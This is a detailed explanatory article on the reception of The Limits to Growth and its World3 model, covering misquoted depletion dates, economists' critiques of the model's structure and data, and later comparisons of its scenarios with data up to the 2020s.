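Passell, Roberts and Ross wrote in their 1972 review that world reserves of silver, tungsten and mercury would be exhausted within 40 years. They presented this as part of the simulated future, although the simulation contains none of the three metals. The figure of 40 years appears to come from the static indices in the table, which are 16 years for silver, 40 for tungsten and 13 for mercury. The reviewers also said that every run ends in collapse, but the stabilized world run does not. They did not say that anything would run out by 1990 or 2000, since 40 years from their review would be 2012.

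*Cassandra's curse*, Ugo Bardi's essay on the book's reputation, published by Resilience, traces the famous dates to a 1989 *Forbes* article by Ronald Bailey, the magazine's science editor, who revived the reviewers' point and attached a year to each mineral. Adding the exponential index to 1972 gives almost exactly his years. The last two columns below repeat this addition with the book's figures for five times the reserves.

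| Resource | Exponential index (years) | Bailey's date | Index with five times the reserves (years) | Date on that basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 9 | 1981 | 29 | 2001 |
| Mercury | 13 | 1985 | 41 | 2013 |
| Tin | 15 | 1987 | 61 | 2033 |
| Zinc | 18 | 1990 | 50 | 2022 |
| Oil | 20 | 1992 | 50 | 2022 |
| Copper | 21 | 1993 | 48 | 2020 |
| Lead | 21 | 1993 | 64 | 2036 |
| Natural gas | 22 | 1993 | 49 | 2021 |

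Bailey stated that his dates assumed 1972 rates of growth, but he left out the other assumption, that reserves would stay fixed, and ignored the neighbouring column, which did not assume this. That column does not make the table a good forecast, because six of its eight dates have also passed and the world has not run out of any of those six resources.

Bailey repeated the charge in a 1993 book, and other writers dropped even the condition about growth. Gregg Easterbrook wrote in *A Moment on the Earth* (1995) that the report had projected that petroleum would run out by the 1990s. In 2008 the Canadian columnist Dan Gardner wrote that, according to the report, zinc, gold, tin, copper, oil and natural gas would be "completely gone by 1992". The Tyee, a Canadian news site, replied that year that the claim is not in the book. *The Limits to Constraint*, the Wilson Quarterly's summary of a 2012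 essay by Bjørn Lomborg, still lists the exhaustion of oil, gas and copper among the report's false predictions. The most extreme version came from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, which wrote in a 1992 text quoted by Donella Meadows that the book's thesis was that modern society would be doomed by the 1980s.

She had met Easterbrook a few years before his book came out and asked him how to stop the story, which he later repeated himself. He explained that journalists looked things up in a computerized database of earlier articles, so each repetition added an entry and made another repetition more likely. All she could do was wait for someone to repeat it and get a correction into the database.

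### What the authors did to invite it

Meadows and colleagues are partly to blame for how people read the table. They introduced the exponential index as the "probable lifetime" of each resource, and wrote that copper "would actually last only 21 years" at the present rate of growth. Their warning that reality would be more complicated came after the table, in a separate paragraph. The table also gave exact numbers for familiar resources such as oil and gold, while the book's main graphs had hardly any, so a journalist who wanted a date would naturally take it from the table.

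*The Limits to Growth* opens its discussion of minerals with a quotation from a report by the US Council on Environmental Quality, a government body, which feared shortages of silver, tin and uranium by the end of the century. This is the closest the book comes to forecasting mineral scarcity by 2000.

The Limits to Growth said that if population growth and the land needed per person did not change, there would be a "desperate land shortage before the year 2000", even if farmers cultivated every suitable hectare. It added that each doubling of yields would delay the shortage by about 30 years, so this too is a projection and not a forecast. Still, this passage gives critics a much better example of the book raising the alarm about the year 2000 than the table of minerals does.

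Readers can also easily confuse the deadline for acting on a slow-moving danger with the date of the harm. The book begins with U Thant, the United Nations secretary-general, saying in 1969 that the world had perhaps ten years left to bring its problems under control, and the Club of Rome's commentary demanded a significant change of direction within the decade. An early deadline makes sense even if the harm is decades away, because action can take decades to have an effect. Two years after publication, Time reported that the book had predicted mass suffocation or starvation "soon after the turn of the century", which was too early for any of the main runs. Creative Computing's *Doomsday, Says MIT Computer, May Be Just 100 Years Away* (1976) reprinted a press report that got the century right.

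Dennis Meadows also encouraged the early reading. According to The New York Review of Books, an interviewer asked him in the mid-1970s whether he still thought the limits were close. He replied that nothing had changed the book's basic ideas, and that three years earlier few people would have believed him if he had predicted an energy crisis, massive famine and the formation of cartels. The reviewer objected that the shortages of food and oil had almost nothing to do with the difficulties the book described. Anyone who counts the expensive oil of the 1970s as evidence for the book must also count the cheap oil of the 1990s as evidence against it.

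## The objections to the model's structure and data

The most serious critics of *The Limits to Growth* objected to the model itself as well as the dates on its graphs. Some of their objections, if correct, would only move the decline by a few decades. Others would remove the overshoot, or leave it plausible but with no reason to trust World3's numbers.

### Scarcity without prices

Carl Kaysen, the economist who directed the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, thought the model left out one of the most elementary ideas in economics. He told Oltmans (1975), in *Debate sobre el crecimiento*, that when something becomes scarce its price rises, which changes how much of it people want. In his 1972 review, quoted in The New York Review of Books, he argued that the limits that matter are the cost of using resources and the scope for new technology. Even farmland is not fixed, because people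 can irrigate dry land, drain swamps and clear forests.

Land and ores become more expensive in World3, but people in the standard run don't respond by using less. Resource use per person depends only on income, so factories don't recycle copper or switch to aluminium when copper becomes expensive.

The MIT growth theorist Robert Solow concluded in *Is the End of the World at Hand?* (1973) that the team had assumed its own result. Spodek's *Finally, a critic of Limits to Growth* reprints passages in which Solow reduces the model to a few assumptions: resource stocks are finite, the economy uses them ever faster, and nothing gradually slows that use as exhaustion approaches. Solow wrote that these assumptions already imply collapse, so one hardly needs a computer to find it.

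The last assumption makes a large difference. If people use 1/250 of the remaining resources each year, use falls as the stock does. After a century, two thirds of the stock is left and yearly use has fallen by a third, without a sudden shortage. If use instead grows by 4 per cent a year from the same starting level, the stock runs out in 60 years. Real users respond to prices to some degree, but the standard run leaves this response out.

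The technology runs answer part of the objection, because they include much of what higher prices would cause, and pollution still ended growth. The separate chromium model did include a rising price, but it only delayed depletion. Prices are also less orderly in practice than in Kaysen's account. The New York Review of Books pointed out that copper rose from about $2,000 a ton to more than $3,000 and then fell to $1,500 within a year, for reasons that had little to do with how much copper was left.

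The economists admitted that pollution was a harder problem for them. Solow explained that factories and drivers pollute too much because they use air and water without paying for them. He wanted governments to charge for each unit of waste, and cited an estimate that a decent clean-up would cost about 2 per cent of US national income by 2000. In an interview in Oltmans's *On Growth* (1974), William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, agreed that the price system could not be expected to deliver clean air and water. By 1992 he was complaining that legislators had not been persuaded by the idea of pollution taxes.

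World3's lack of a price mechanism is a strong objection to the overshoot in the standard run, where resource depletion ends growth. The objection is much weaker against the double-resources run, where pollution ends growth, because a price can restrain pollution only if a government imposes it.

### Weak data

Nordhaus made the best-known attack on the data in his 1973 article "World Dynamics: Measurement without Data", which was about World2, Forrester's smaller model, not World3. He complained that World2 had 43 variables and 22 nonlinear relationships, and that "not a single relationship or variable is drawn from actual data or empirical studies".

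Nordhaus tested the equation that links population growth to the material standard of living. In World2, a richer population grows faster if food, crowding and pollution stay the same. He plotted this relationship beside data on birth rates and national income in several countries, where birth rates fell as income rose. He told Oltmans that correcting this one assumption would change the results completely, and that he thought the World3 team had made the same mistake.

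Forrester, Low and Mass (1974) replied in *The debate on World dynamics* that Nordhaus had compared a curve showing the effect of income on birth rates, with everything else held constant, to data from real countries, where food supply, crowding and pollution also differ and change over time. Ugo Bardi, a chemist who defends *The Limits to Growth*, writes in Resilience's *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (2018) that Forrester's group then ran the whole model with all the variables changing together. They found that its birth rates fell with rising income much as the real ones did.

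That reply refutes the claim that the data contradict World2, but it does not show that the data support the model, because a model with dozens of adjustable curves can match a general downward trend in many ways. In any case, Nordhaus was wrong about World3, in which richer parents want fewer children. Halting population growth alone did not prevent overshoot in that model either.

The wider complaint about data does apply to World3. Sam Cole, a mathematical physicist at the University of Sussex, found that the only real data in World2 appeared to be the world's population in 1900 and 1970. He concluded that World3 had three times as many equations as World2 but no better data, according to eoinaldo's *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*. The World3 team sometimes compared rich and poor countries at a single date and assumed that a poor country would come to resemble a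 rich one as its income grew. That can mislead, because countries differ in many ways besides income.

Bardi defends the models by saying that both teams chose their constants to fit the historical record, even though they left the historical figures off their graphs. He compares this to Newton, who proposed a law of gravity and then checked that it produced the right orbits, rather than deriving it by fitting a curve to the planets' positions. The comparison of methods is fair, but astronomers could check Newton's law against precise observations of many bodies, while World3 describes a single world with a single history.

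In American Scientist, Hayes compares World3 with climate models. Both follow stocks and flows over many decades and depend on feedback. But hundreds of researchers have spent decades collecting climate data and measuring the uncertainty in them, and much of the underlying physics is well known. A dozen or so people built World3 in a year or two, and nobody calculated how errors in its 400 constants would affect the result.

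*Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a system has 250 independent uncertain quantities, the odds are about even that at least one will turn out more than three standard deviations from its expected value. With 400, the chance rises to about two in three. World3's constants are not all independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that at least one of them is probably badly wrong. The paper, which is about models of energy supply, recommends using such models to find mechanisms that people can explain and test without the model. Overshoot caused by a delayed response is one such mechanism. The objection about data undermines the values on World3's graphs, but not this mechanism.

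### Pessimistic assumptions and technical progress

The longest critique was *Models of Doom* (1973), by Cole and his Sussex colleagues Christopher Freeman, Marie Jahoda and Keith Pavitt. They argued that a few unduly pessimistic assumptions produced the collapse in the model. Meadows and colleagues had written that in every doubtful case they tried to make "the most optimistic estimate of unknown quantities".

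Both descriptions are partly right. The team was generous about the size of the resource stock but much less generous about rates of improvement, because most technologies in its model improved once and then stopped improving.

How much this matters is clearest from Nordhaus's second critique. Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, reviewed the second edition, *Beyond the Limits*, and replaced its 150 or so equations with one that a reader can solve on paper. Output depends on technology, labour, resources, land and capital. Land is fixed, people use up a constant share $\mu$ of the remaining resources each year, capital grows in line with output, and population grows at a rate $n$. If technology improves at a rate $h$, output per person grows at

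$$g = \frac{h - (1-\omega-\delta)\,n - \lambda\mu}{1-\delta},$$

where $\omega$, $\lambda$ and $\delta$ measure how strongly output depends on labour, resources and capital. Nordhaus set them at 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2, with population growing by 1 per cent a year and resources shrinking by 0.5 per cent. Income per person then rises as long as

$$h > 0.2 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.005 = 0.0025,$$

or a quarter of one per cent a year. In developed countries, productivity had historically grown by 1 to 2 per cent, four to eight times as fast. With no technical progress at all, income per person falls by about 0.3 per cent a year. With progress of 1 per cent it rises by about 0.9 per cent.

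Most of the drag in this calculation comes from more people sharing the same land. Resources account for only a fifth of it, because in the equation capital and labour can always replace them. Halving the supply of resources reduces output by 7 per cent, and cutting it to a hundredth reduces output by 37 per cent. But if some material is essential, so that each unit of output needs a minimum amount of it, output must eventually shrink as fast as the supply does unless technology keeps reducing that minimum. Nordhaus called this a "lethal condition" and listed three more: land that is essential for food, a population that grows whenever income rises, and a pollutant that builds up towards a catastrophic threshold.

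He therefore did not claim to have refuted the report. He wrote that if one of the lethal conditions held, even a perfect price system could not prevent decline, because prices can signal absolute scarcity but cannot remove it. He thought neither his equation nor World3 could determine whether any of those conditions holds in the real economy.

His calculation also rules out overshoot, which is unavoidable in the standard run. It has no delays, and its users reduce their consumption smoothly as the stock falls. Nordhaus said in a footnote that he had largely ignored overshoot. He did establish that the end of growth in World3 depends on technology standing still between one-time improvements, which weakens the case for the model's projected pattern as well as its dates. But a pollutant whose effects appear decades late remains a danger, since general productivity growth does not reduce that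 danger unless some of the growth goes into cutting emissions.

The Sussex group also ran the model from an earlier date. According to eoinaldo, starting it in 1850 instead of 1900 produced a collapse in 1970. Guliyeva and colleagues report instead that the earlier start moved the collapse by only twenty years. They also report Bardi's reply that anyone who changes the starting year must refit all the constants to the history of the new period.

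This reply makes the test less damaging to the team's arithmetic but casts doubt on the model's constants. These stand for lasting features of the world, such as how extra food affects lifespan or how income affects family size. If they need changing to cover the fifty years before 1900, there is little reason to hold them fixed for the 130 years after 1970.

### Sensitivity to small changes

The mathematicians Vermeulen and de Jongh reported in 1976 that the fall in world population disappeared when they changed three of World3's parameters by 10 per cent each, starting in 1975. More, in *Limits of Limits to Growth*, a hostile survey of the report, cites this result as one of the model's fatal errors. It counts against the World3 team's claim that its conclusion was robust. The changes don't affect the simulated years from 1900 to 1970, so a good match with data from that period cannot show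 which set of parameters is right.

Such small changes can add up in the equation for the growth of capital. With the round figures used earlier, reinvestment adds 9.5 per cent a year to industrial capital and wear removes 7.1 per cent. Growth is the difference, 2.4 per cent, so a modest change in either rate has a large effect on it.

| | Round figures | Each 10% less favourable to growth | Each 10% more favourable to growth |
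|---|---|---|---|
| Share of output going into new factories | 30% | 27% | 33% |
| Capital needed per dollar of yearly output | $3.00 | $3.30 | $2.70 |
| Life of a factory or machine | 14 years | 12.6 years | 15.4 years |
| Yearly growth of industrial capital | +2.4% | −0.2% | +5.1% |

In the middle column, industry stops growing while resources are still plentiful. A run like this would avoid collapse only by avoiding growth, which is what Meadows and colleagues said the world would have to do. In the last column, capital doubles in 14 years instead of 29 and reaches any limit far sooner. These figures illustrate how sensitive the capital loop is, and they are a reason to check whether any run without a collapse still contains the growth.

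In *Beyond the Limits*, Meadows and colleagues defended the model by reporting that they had tried thousands of runs over the years, and that overshoot and collapse had been "by far the most frequent outcome". This shows that the pattern does not depend on one particular setting. But the team chose which runs to try, and all of them shared the same structure, so the frequency of this outcome among them does not measure its probability in the world.

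Nordhaus also used a very small model to show that models of this general kind can be unpredictable. In it, output depends on the number of workers, and births rise with income. With one pair of coefficients output grew steadily, with another it rose and fell regularly, and with a third it fluctuated without any pattern. In the third case, a tiny difference at the start led to a completely different path. This example does not establish that World3 itself is unpredictable. More recently, Castro (2012), as summarised by Guliyeva and colleagues, argued that claims of collapse based on simulation alone are premature because the key variables are so uncertain.

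World3's sensitivity to its inputs undermines its dates the most. The growth rate of capital largely determines when the model reaches a limit, and it depends on the saving rate and the life of machines, which few people would claim to know for the next century to within 10 per cent. The pattern of overshoot is less sensitive, because a run that keeps the growth and the delays usually overshoots whatever the exact numbers are.

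### One world, one resource, one pollutant

Vaclav Smil, an energy scholar who knew World3's programming language and went through the model line by line, thought its broad categories made it worthless. He was astonished to find a single variable for nonrenewable resources. It combines liquid oil, which is limited but replaceable by other fuels, with phosphate rock, which is irreplaceable but exists in immense deposits. He objected equally to a pollution variable that combined short-lived gases with long-lived radioactive waste. Smil did not believe in endless growth himself, and he called the idea of sustainable growth at healthy rates an oxymoron.

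His point about resources is sound. Treating all resources as a single stock hides an early shortage of one essential material, but it also allows a general shortage in the model even though, as Nordhaus told Oltmans, some materials are nearly unlimited. His point about pollution is less fair, because the team meant the variable to cover only long-lived substances.

Even among long-lived pollutants, an average hides differences in persistence, and persistence is what causes overshoot. A decade after emissions stop, most of a substance that breaks down in five years is gone, while most of one that lasts more than a century remains. Each pollutant therefore needs its own calculation.

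Nordhaus showed what such a calculation looks like, using carbon dioxide. Let $P$ be the amount of a pollutant above its natural level, $\nu$ the emissions per unit of output $Y$, and $\alpha$ the share that natural processes remove each year:

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = \nu Y - \alpha P.$$

If $P$ must stay below a threshold $P^*$, output can never settle above $Y^* = \alpha P^*/\nu$. A doubling of carbon dioxide adds about 600 billion tons of carbon to the air. Nordhaus assumed that the gas stays there for about 120 years, so natural processes would remove about 5 billion tons a year. About two thirds of emissions remain in the air at first, so the world could emit 7.5 billion tons a year without going above a doubling. In 1992 it was emitting about 6 billion. If a doubling were catastrophic and emissions per unit of output could not fall, the economy could therefore grow by only another quarter.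 Nordhaus stressed that nobody had shown either condition to be realistic, but the example still yields a limit to growth from one pollutant and one equation, without World3 or its averages.

Treating the world as a single region causes similar problems. Cole found that the results became inconsistent when he split the model into developed and developing countries. The Club of Rome's second report, published in 1974, used a model with ten regions.

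Some of the frankest criticism came from Donella Meadows herself, in *Groping in the Dark* (1982). She wrote that she had great confidence in the model's basic conclusion that the world system was unstable, but only mixed confidence in its numbers, some of which she called "pure guesses". She also named three structural assumptions she found both dubious and important enough to worry about.

She questioned the model's fixed ratio of capital to output, which means that the thousandth factory adds as much as the first. In reality, extra machines tend to add less and less unless technology improves. With the round figures above, growth would stop by itself if the capital needed for a dollar of yearly output rose from three dollars to four. She also doubted the rule that new factories get only what other uses leave over. In a food shortage, governments and firms might protect investment and cut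 consumption instead. Finally, she questioned the assumption that labour has hardly any effect on output.

All three assumptions belong to the capital loop, which drives both the boom and the decline in the standard run, so her list is a more serious problem for that pattern than Smil's complaint about categories. His complaint mainly affects the dates and the meaning of the numbers.

### Values built into the scenarios

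Another objection concerns which futures the team chose to simulate. *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) treats the twelve runs as a ranking of ways to organise society. Every path based on growth ends in collapse, whether the society is capitalist or socialist, and only halting the growth of population, industry and pollution together avoids it. The article argues that a model without property, class or rival states turns a conflict over who gets what into a management problem for humanity as a whole, although the consequences would differ greatly between political systems. It does not accuse the team of designing the model for political ends.

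More, objecting from the opposite direction, counts nine policies in the stabilized run and argues that a society could carry them out everywhere, for decades, only through coercion and central control. Even in the gentler version with two-child families, the model cannot represent how a government would persuade or compel couples to comply, so neither version tests whether the policies are possible.

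The 1992 edition shows how easily readers can miss a judgment about the good life when it is expressed as a number. It described a sustainable world with industrial output of $350 per person a year, and compared this with the level in South Korea. Nordhaus replied that South Korea's income per person was $7,190, and that $350 would leave everyone about as poor as people in Somalia or Chad. Dennis Meadows explained to him that the $350 meant consumer goods in 1968 dollars. Nordhaus converted this to an income of about $1,900 in 1990 prices, still less than a tenth of the average in rich countries.

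These objections bear on the remedy, because the team presented a level of income and an equal halt to growth for everyone as though the model had produced them. They don't affect whether an economy with growth, limits and delays overshoots. In *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, a RAND critique of the model as a policy tool, Allen (1975) concluded that Forrester and Meadows generally overstated the case for it.

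## How the scenarios compare with fifty years of data

Critics in the 1970s could judge World3 only by its equations and assumptions, but later researchers could also compare its runs with what happened after 1970. For about forty years, the world stayed close to the standard run on most of the quantities World3 tracks. But in that run industrial output starts to fall around 2015, which did not happen. Also, the runs that end in collapse look much like the one that does not until about 2020.

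### The standard run against data to 2010

Graham Turner of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, made the first full comparison in 2008. He compared data for 1970 to 2000 with three of the 1972 runs (standard, comprehensive technology and stabilized world). He took population, births and deaths directly from official statistics. For most other variables he needed a *proxy*, a measured quantity that stands in for an unmeasured one. He used calories for food, a United Nations index of production for industry, electricity use and literacy for services, carbon dioxide for pollution, and fossil fuels for all nonrenewable resources.

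By 2000, food per person was within about 5 per cent of the standard run, and industrial output per person and pollution were within about 15 per cent. The other two runs matched the data less closely. Services per person in the comprehensive-technology run were 35 per cent above the electricity figures and 80 per cent above the literacy figures, and population in the stabilized-world run was about 25 per cent too low. The standard run got population right partly by luck, because it overestimated both births and deaths and the errors cancelled.

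Even so, the population result counts in the model's favour. If the 1970 growth rate had continued, the world would have had more than 10 billion people by 2020, but it had about 7.8 billion. People had fewer children as they grew richer, much as they do in World3.

Turner (2012), in *On the Cusp of Global Collapse?*, used data to 2010 and still found the standard run closest, with the collapse starting at about 2015. Turner (2014), in *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, gave a fuller timetable, in which death rates would rise from about 2020 and population would shrink by half a billion a decade from about 2030. His industrial figures stopped in 2007, just before the financial crisis, and he suggested that the crisis might be the start of the collapse. The Australian economist John Quiggin (2015), in *Is global collapse imminent?*, was unconvinced. He thought it a bold prediction to make with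 2015 less than four months away, and he reopened the discussion a year later.

The collapse did not happen, and manufacturing output per person rose by about 16 per cent between 2015 and 2023, according to UN figures. Turner had read the standard run as predicting when events would happen, which Meadows and colleagues had warned against, and its timing was wrong for industry.

He had a better argument about the cause of the decline, the growing share of industry's machinery that goes into extraction. Nobody records that share for the whole world, but energy researchers do estimate how much energy an oil company gets back for each unit it spends. If machines in the oil industry use about as much energy per dollar as machines elsewhere, then

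$$\text{share of capital used for extraction} \approx \frac{1}{\text{energy return on energy invested}}.$$

Estimates of the energy return on energy invested in oil ran from 10 to 20, which means that 5 to 10 per cent of the energy produced went into obtaining it. In World3, the share of capital used to obtain resources is about 10 per cent when half of the resources are gone, which is roughly how depleted Turner thought conventional oil was at the time. The figures agree, but only where the share rises slowly. Industry shrinks in the model when the share climbs towards 50 per cent, and no data yet cover that range.

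Turner also tried a version in which new techniques keep extraction cheap until only about a tenth of the resources are left. The collapse came one or two decades later and was steeper. He then repeated Vermeulen and de Jongh's test with three slightly changed constants. In his rerun, industrial output per person stayed flat for decades and then declined, so the changes postponed the collapse without preventing it. This weakens their objection to the overshoot pattern, although a delay of decades confirms that the model can't reliably predict when a collapse would happen.

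### Measuring the gap between model and data

Turner and most of his successors summed up the match in one number, the normalized root mean square deviation (NRMSD). If $m_t$ is the model's value in year $t$, $d_t$ the real one and $N$ the number of years, then

$$\text{NRMSD} = \frac{\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum (m_t - d_t)^2}}{\frac{1}{N}\sum d_t}.$$

Suppose the real values in three successive years are 100, 110 and 120, and the model gives 105, 110 and 135. The gaps are 5, 0 and 15. Their squares average 83.3, and the square root of that is 9.1. Dividing this by the average real value, 110, gives an NRMSD of 0.08, so the model is typically off by about 8 per cent. Squaring gives large gaps extra weight.

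The NRMSD depends heavily on whether one compares levels or growth rates. In the same example, the real quantity grew by 10.0 and then 9.1 per cent, while the model's grew by 4.8 and then 22.7 per cent. Those growth rates give an NRMSD of 1.08, thirteen times the value for levels, although both are calculated from the same six numbers. A score of 1 can therefore reflect a large error in levels or a modest error in growth rates.

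In Turner's first comparison, which compared the levels of variables, every variable in the standard run except the death rate scored below 0.2. The measure is also slow to register a turning point because it averages over the whole period. The economy in a run could start to shrink in the last few years while the real economy kept growing, and the run could still score well.

### Ten variables and four runs

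Gaya Herrington, then at the accounting firm KPMG, made a larger comparison in 2021. Her paper *Update to limits to growth* compared data ending between 2015 and 2020 with four runs of World3-03, including the double-resources run that Turner had left out. The ten variables were population, fertility, mortality, food, industrial output, services, resources, pollution, human welfare and the ecological footprint, which is the area of land needed to supply people and absorb their waste.

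For each variable, she measured the gap between model and data in the latest value (acceptable up to 20 per cent), the gap in the recent rate of change (up to 50 per cent), and the NRMSD (up to 20 per cent). She then counted how often each run came closest to the data while staying within those limits, and counted every run in a tie. The upper rows of the table show how far the model's latest value was above or below the data.

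| | Standard | Double-resources | Comprehensive-technology | Stabilized-world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | −6% | −5% | −5% | −11% |
| Food per person | −15% | −14% | −12% | −10% |
| Human welfare | −4% | −2% | −1% | −1% |
| Ecological footprint | +15% | +19% | +18% | +13% |
| Times closest, out of ten variables | 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 |

Two of the variables had no qualifying run. Herrington concluded that the world was most closely following either the double-resources run or the comprehensive-technology run. Growth stops in both within a decade or so of 2020, but collapse follows only in the double-resources run.

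The upper rows give little basis for ranking the runs. On food, the best and worst runs are 5 percentage points apart, while Herrington allowed 20 for errors in the data and the model. The stabilized-world run ranked last, but its levels of food and ecological footprint were the closest of the four to the data. Its new policies begin only in 2002, so it had less than twenty years to diverge from the others.

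With levels this close, the count depended mainly on rates of change. These are unstable for anything that changes slowly, because the formula divides by a number near zero when the real quantity has hardly moved in five years. The model's rate of change for food was off by 193 to 342 per cent, depending on the run. Herrington used human welfare to show how fragile the count was. The comprehensive-technology run got the point for welfare because its rate was off by 40 per cent, within the limit of 50, while two other runs were off by 62 and 67 per cent. Without that point, the top two runs would have tied at six.

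Turner compared the data with the 1970s runs, while Herrington used the 2004 versions, which diverge from one another later and assume faster technical progress in the comprehensive-technology run. The standard run's drop from first place to third therefore does not mean that the world changed course after Turner's comparisons.

### Fitting the model to recent data

Other researchers have adjusted World3's constants to find the values that make its output match recent history. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Global Systems Today*, changed 16 constants in the double-resources run to fit data from 1995 to 2012. The real world had slower industrial growth and a much larger service sector than the model. To match it, they had to raise the capital needed for a dollar of yearly industrial output from $3.00 to $3.64.

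Pasqualino and colleagues fitted the model twice, first with depletion and pollution switched off and then with both switched on. Both fits gave the figure of $3.64, and the other economic constants barely changed. The researchers took this as a sign that their method was robust. It also means that data from those years cannot distinguish a world near its limits from a world without any. They did not run their version past 2012, so their results are not evidence for or against a collapse.

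In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Arjuna Nebel and three co-authors in Cologne refitted World3-03 to historical data and ran it forward. Their program varied 35 constants one after another and kept the changes that reduced the total normalised root-mean-square deviation (NRMSD) across eight variables, which fell by 18 per cent. In the refitted run, industrial output peaks at about the present, and resource depletion causes a collapse between 2024 and 2030.

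| Variable | Compared by | Standard run | Double-resources run | Refitted run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Level | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Human welfare | Level | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Ecological footprint | Level | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Industrial output | Growth rate | 0.81 | 1.55 | 0.47 |
| Food per person | Growth rate | 1.06 | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| Services per person | Growth rate | 0.93 | 1.01 | 0.62 |
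| Pollution | Growth rate | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Resources | Growth rate | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Weighted total | | 0.3318 | 0.3474 | 0.2719 |

Most of the improvement came from industrial output, services and pollution, which had low weights because the data for them are poor. Food and resources fit slightly worse than in the standard run, and the error for human welfare doubled. The standard and double-resources runs differ by only 0.016 in total, so this comparison hardly distinguishes them either.

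The fitted constants are more worrying than the scores. Of the 21 that changed, these six matter most:

| Constant | Default in the paper | Refitted value |
|---|---|---|
| Average life of industrial capital | 2 years | 15.2 years |
| Delay before pollution does harm | 20 years | 116 years |
| Share of working-age people in the labour force | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| Time to turn land over to towns and industry | 10 years | 0.5 years |
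| Delay in adjusting family size to income | 20 years | 13.4 years |
| Initial resources | 1.0 trillion units | 1.3 trillion units |

The first default, a two-year life for industrial capital, is almost certainly a mistake. Climatematch Academy's code for World3 uses 14 years. If capital lasted only two years, half of it would wear out every year, and with the round figures used earlier in the growth equation, industry would shrink by about 40 per cent a year. Yet in Nebel and colleagues' own graph of the standard run, industry grows through the twentieth century. The real change is probably from 14 years to 15.2, or about 9 per cent, but their paper reports 662 per cent and lists it among the three largest changes. The mistake doesn't affect the refitted run, which uses the new value.

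The value in the third row is impossible, because it would mean more people in the labour force than there are people of working age. The program searched for values that lowered the error, with no limits to keep them within a sensible range.

The pollution delay, which the paper gives as 116 years in its table and 112 in its text, has more serious consequences. Pollution released in 2000 does most of its harm after the model run ends in 2100, so the refitted model can hardly collapse from pollution this century. The finding that depletion comes first therefore depends partly on this delay.

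The long delay may come from how Nebel and colleagues used carbon dioxide data. Turner and Herrington subtracted the 1900 level, about 300 parts per million, because World3 has practically no pollution in that year. Nebel and colleagues describe no such step and compare growth rates of the total concentration. From 1970 to 2020 the total rose by only about a quarter, while the part above the 1900 level roughly quadrupled. Fitting the model to the slower growth requires some way to hold pollution back, and a century's delay does that.

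The date of the collapse depends largely on the size of the resource stock, which the search did not determine reliably. The program ended at 1.3 trillion units when it started from the double-resources figure, but slightly below 1 trillion when it started from the standard figure. Nebel and colleagues acknowledge that their method can get stuck on a good solution and miss a better one. The delay constant for family size is also uncertain. Nebel and colleagues cut it from 20 years to 13, whereas Pasqualino and colleagues had raised it to between 26 and 28 in the same version of the model.

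Costa-Alves, Gourdain and Gallard (2026), in *Numerical Optimization in System Dynamics Models*, ran a newer and faster search to fit 54 constants to 22 data series for 1960 to 2020. Starting from the original constants, they reached an error of 0.826 on their own scale. The best of fifteen other starting points reached 0.803. The values chosen in the 1970s were a good starting point, though 14 of the 22 series describe population, which World3 has always matched well. The largest error was in industrial output per person, which grew too slowly in the model after 2000. They attributed this to the model's lack of steady productivity growth, which Nordhaus had criticised in 1992.

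### Whether the declines around 2020 lasted

Nebel and colleagues thought that the turn might already be visible. The UN's human development index, which combines life expectancy, education and income, had begun to fall in 2019, and its education component followed in 2021. The world's death rate rose in 2020 for the first time since 1964. Industrial production was still growing, but more slowly. But they noted that the Covid-19 pandemic had affected some of these figures and that World3 cannot reproduce such short shocks.

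By the UN's estimates, life expectancy dropped from 72.6 years in 2019 to 70.9 in 2021 but recovered to 73.3 in 2024. The UN Development Programme's 2025 report put the human development index at a record 0.756 for 2023, but found that progress was the slowest since 1990, excluding the pandemic years. World population passed 8.2 billion in 2024, and the UN expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, half a century later than in the standard run. The Food and Agriculture Organization estimated the 2025 cereal harvest at about 3 billion tonnes, the largest ever.

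Carbon dioxide, the pollutant that worries scientists most, also kept rising. The World Meteorological Organization measured an average of 423.9 parts per million in 2024, up by a record 3.5 from the year before. The economy is still growing as well. This combination fits both the years before a pollution crisis in the double-resources run and a future in which the crisis never comes.

In *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, a guest post on a Substack newsletter, Berndt Warm (2026) reran Nebel and colleagues' version of World3 and got the same curves, with industrial output collapsing by 2025 at the latest. Since this had not happened, Warm changed a single constant, the initial stock of resources, until the model's industrial output best matched world motor vehicle production. The stock rose from 1.3 to 1.55 trillion units, which moved the industrial peak to about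 now and the start of population decline to about 2030.

This is weak evidence. Cars are a small part of industry, and Warm treats World3's resource units as tonnes, which they are not. The formula for a stock under growing use implies that the extra resources would delay depletion by only about four years at 4 per cent growth. Warm also found that three different stock sizes fitted the vehicle figures about equally well, and that production figures for 2026 to 2028 would be needed to choose between them. Anyone could keep the predicted collapse a few years ahead indefinitely by raising the assumed stock whenever the slump fails to arrive.

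### Resources and pollution, where the data are weakest

Researchers would need to know how much of the world's resources are left and how much damage its pollution will do to tell whether it is heading for the depletion in the standard run or the pollution crisis in the double-resources run. They have poorer proxies for these two quantities than for any others.

Turner set metals aside as effectively unlimited and counted only fuels, which he treated as interchangeable. His estimates of the original supply still ranged from 60,000 to 150,000 exajoules, depending mainly on how much coal people would be willing to burn. The scenario that best matched the data depended on which estimate was used. On the low estimate, 76 per cent of the supply was left in 2000, close to the standard run's 72 per cent. On the high estimate, 91 per cent was left, almost exactly as in the comprehensive-technology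 run.

Herrington used similar estimates but reported the same resource curve for the standard and double-resources runs, on the grounds that both start at 100 per cent in 1900. The curves cannot be the same if the two runs use resources at about the same rate, because a stock twice as large would lose only half as large a share. Her comparison therefore could not test the size of the initial resource stock, which is the only assumption that differs between the two runs.

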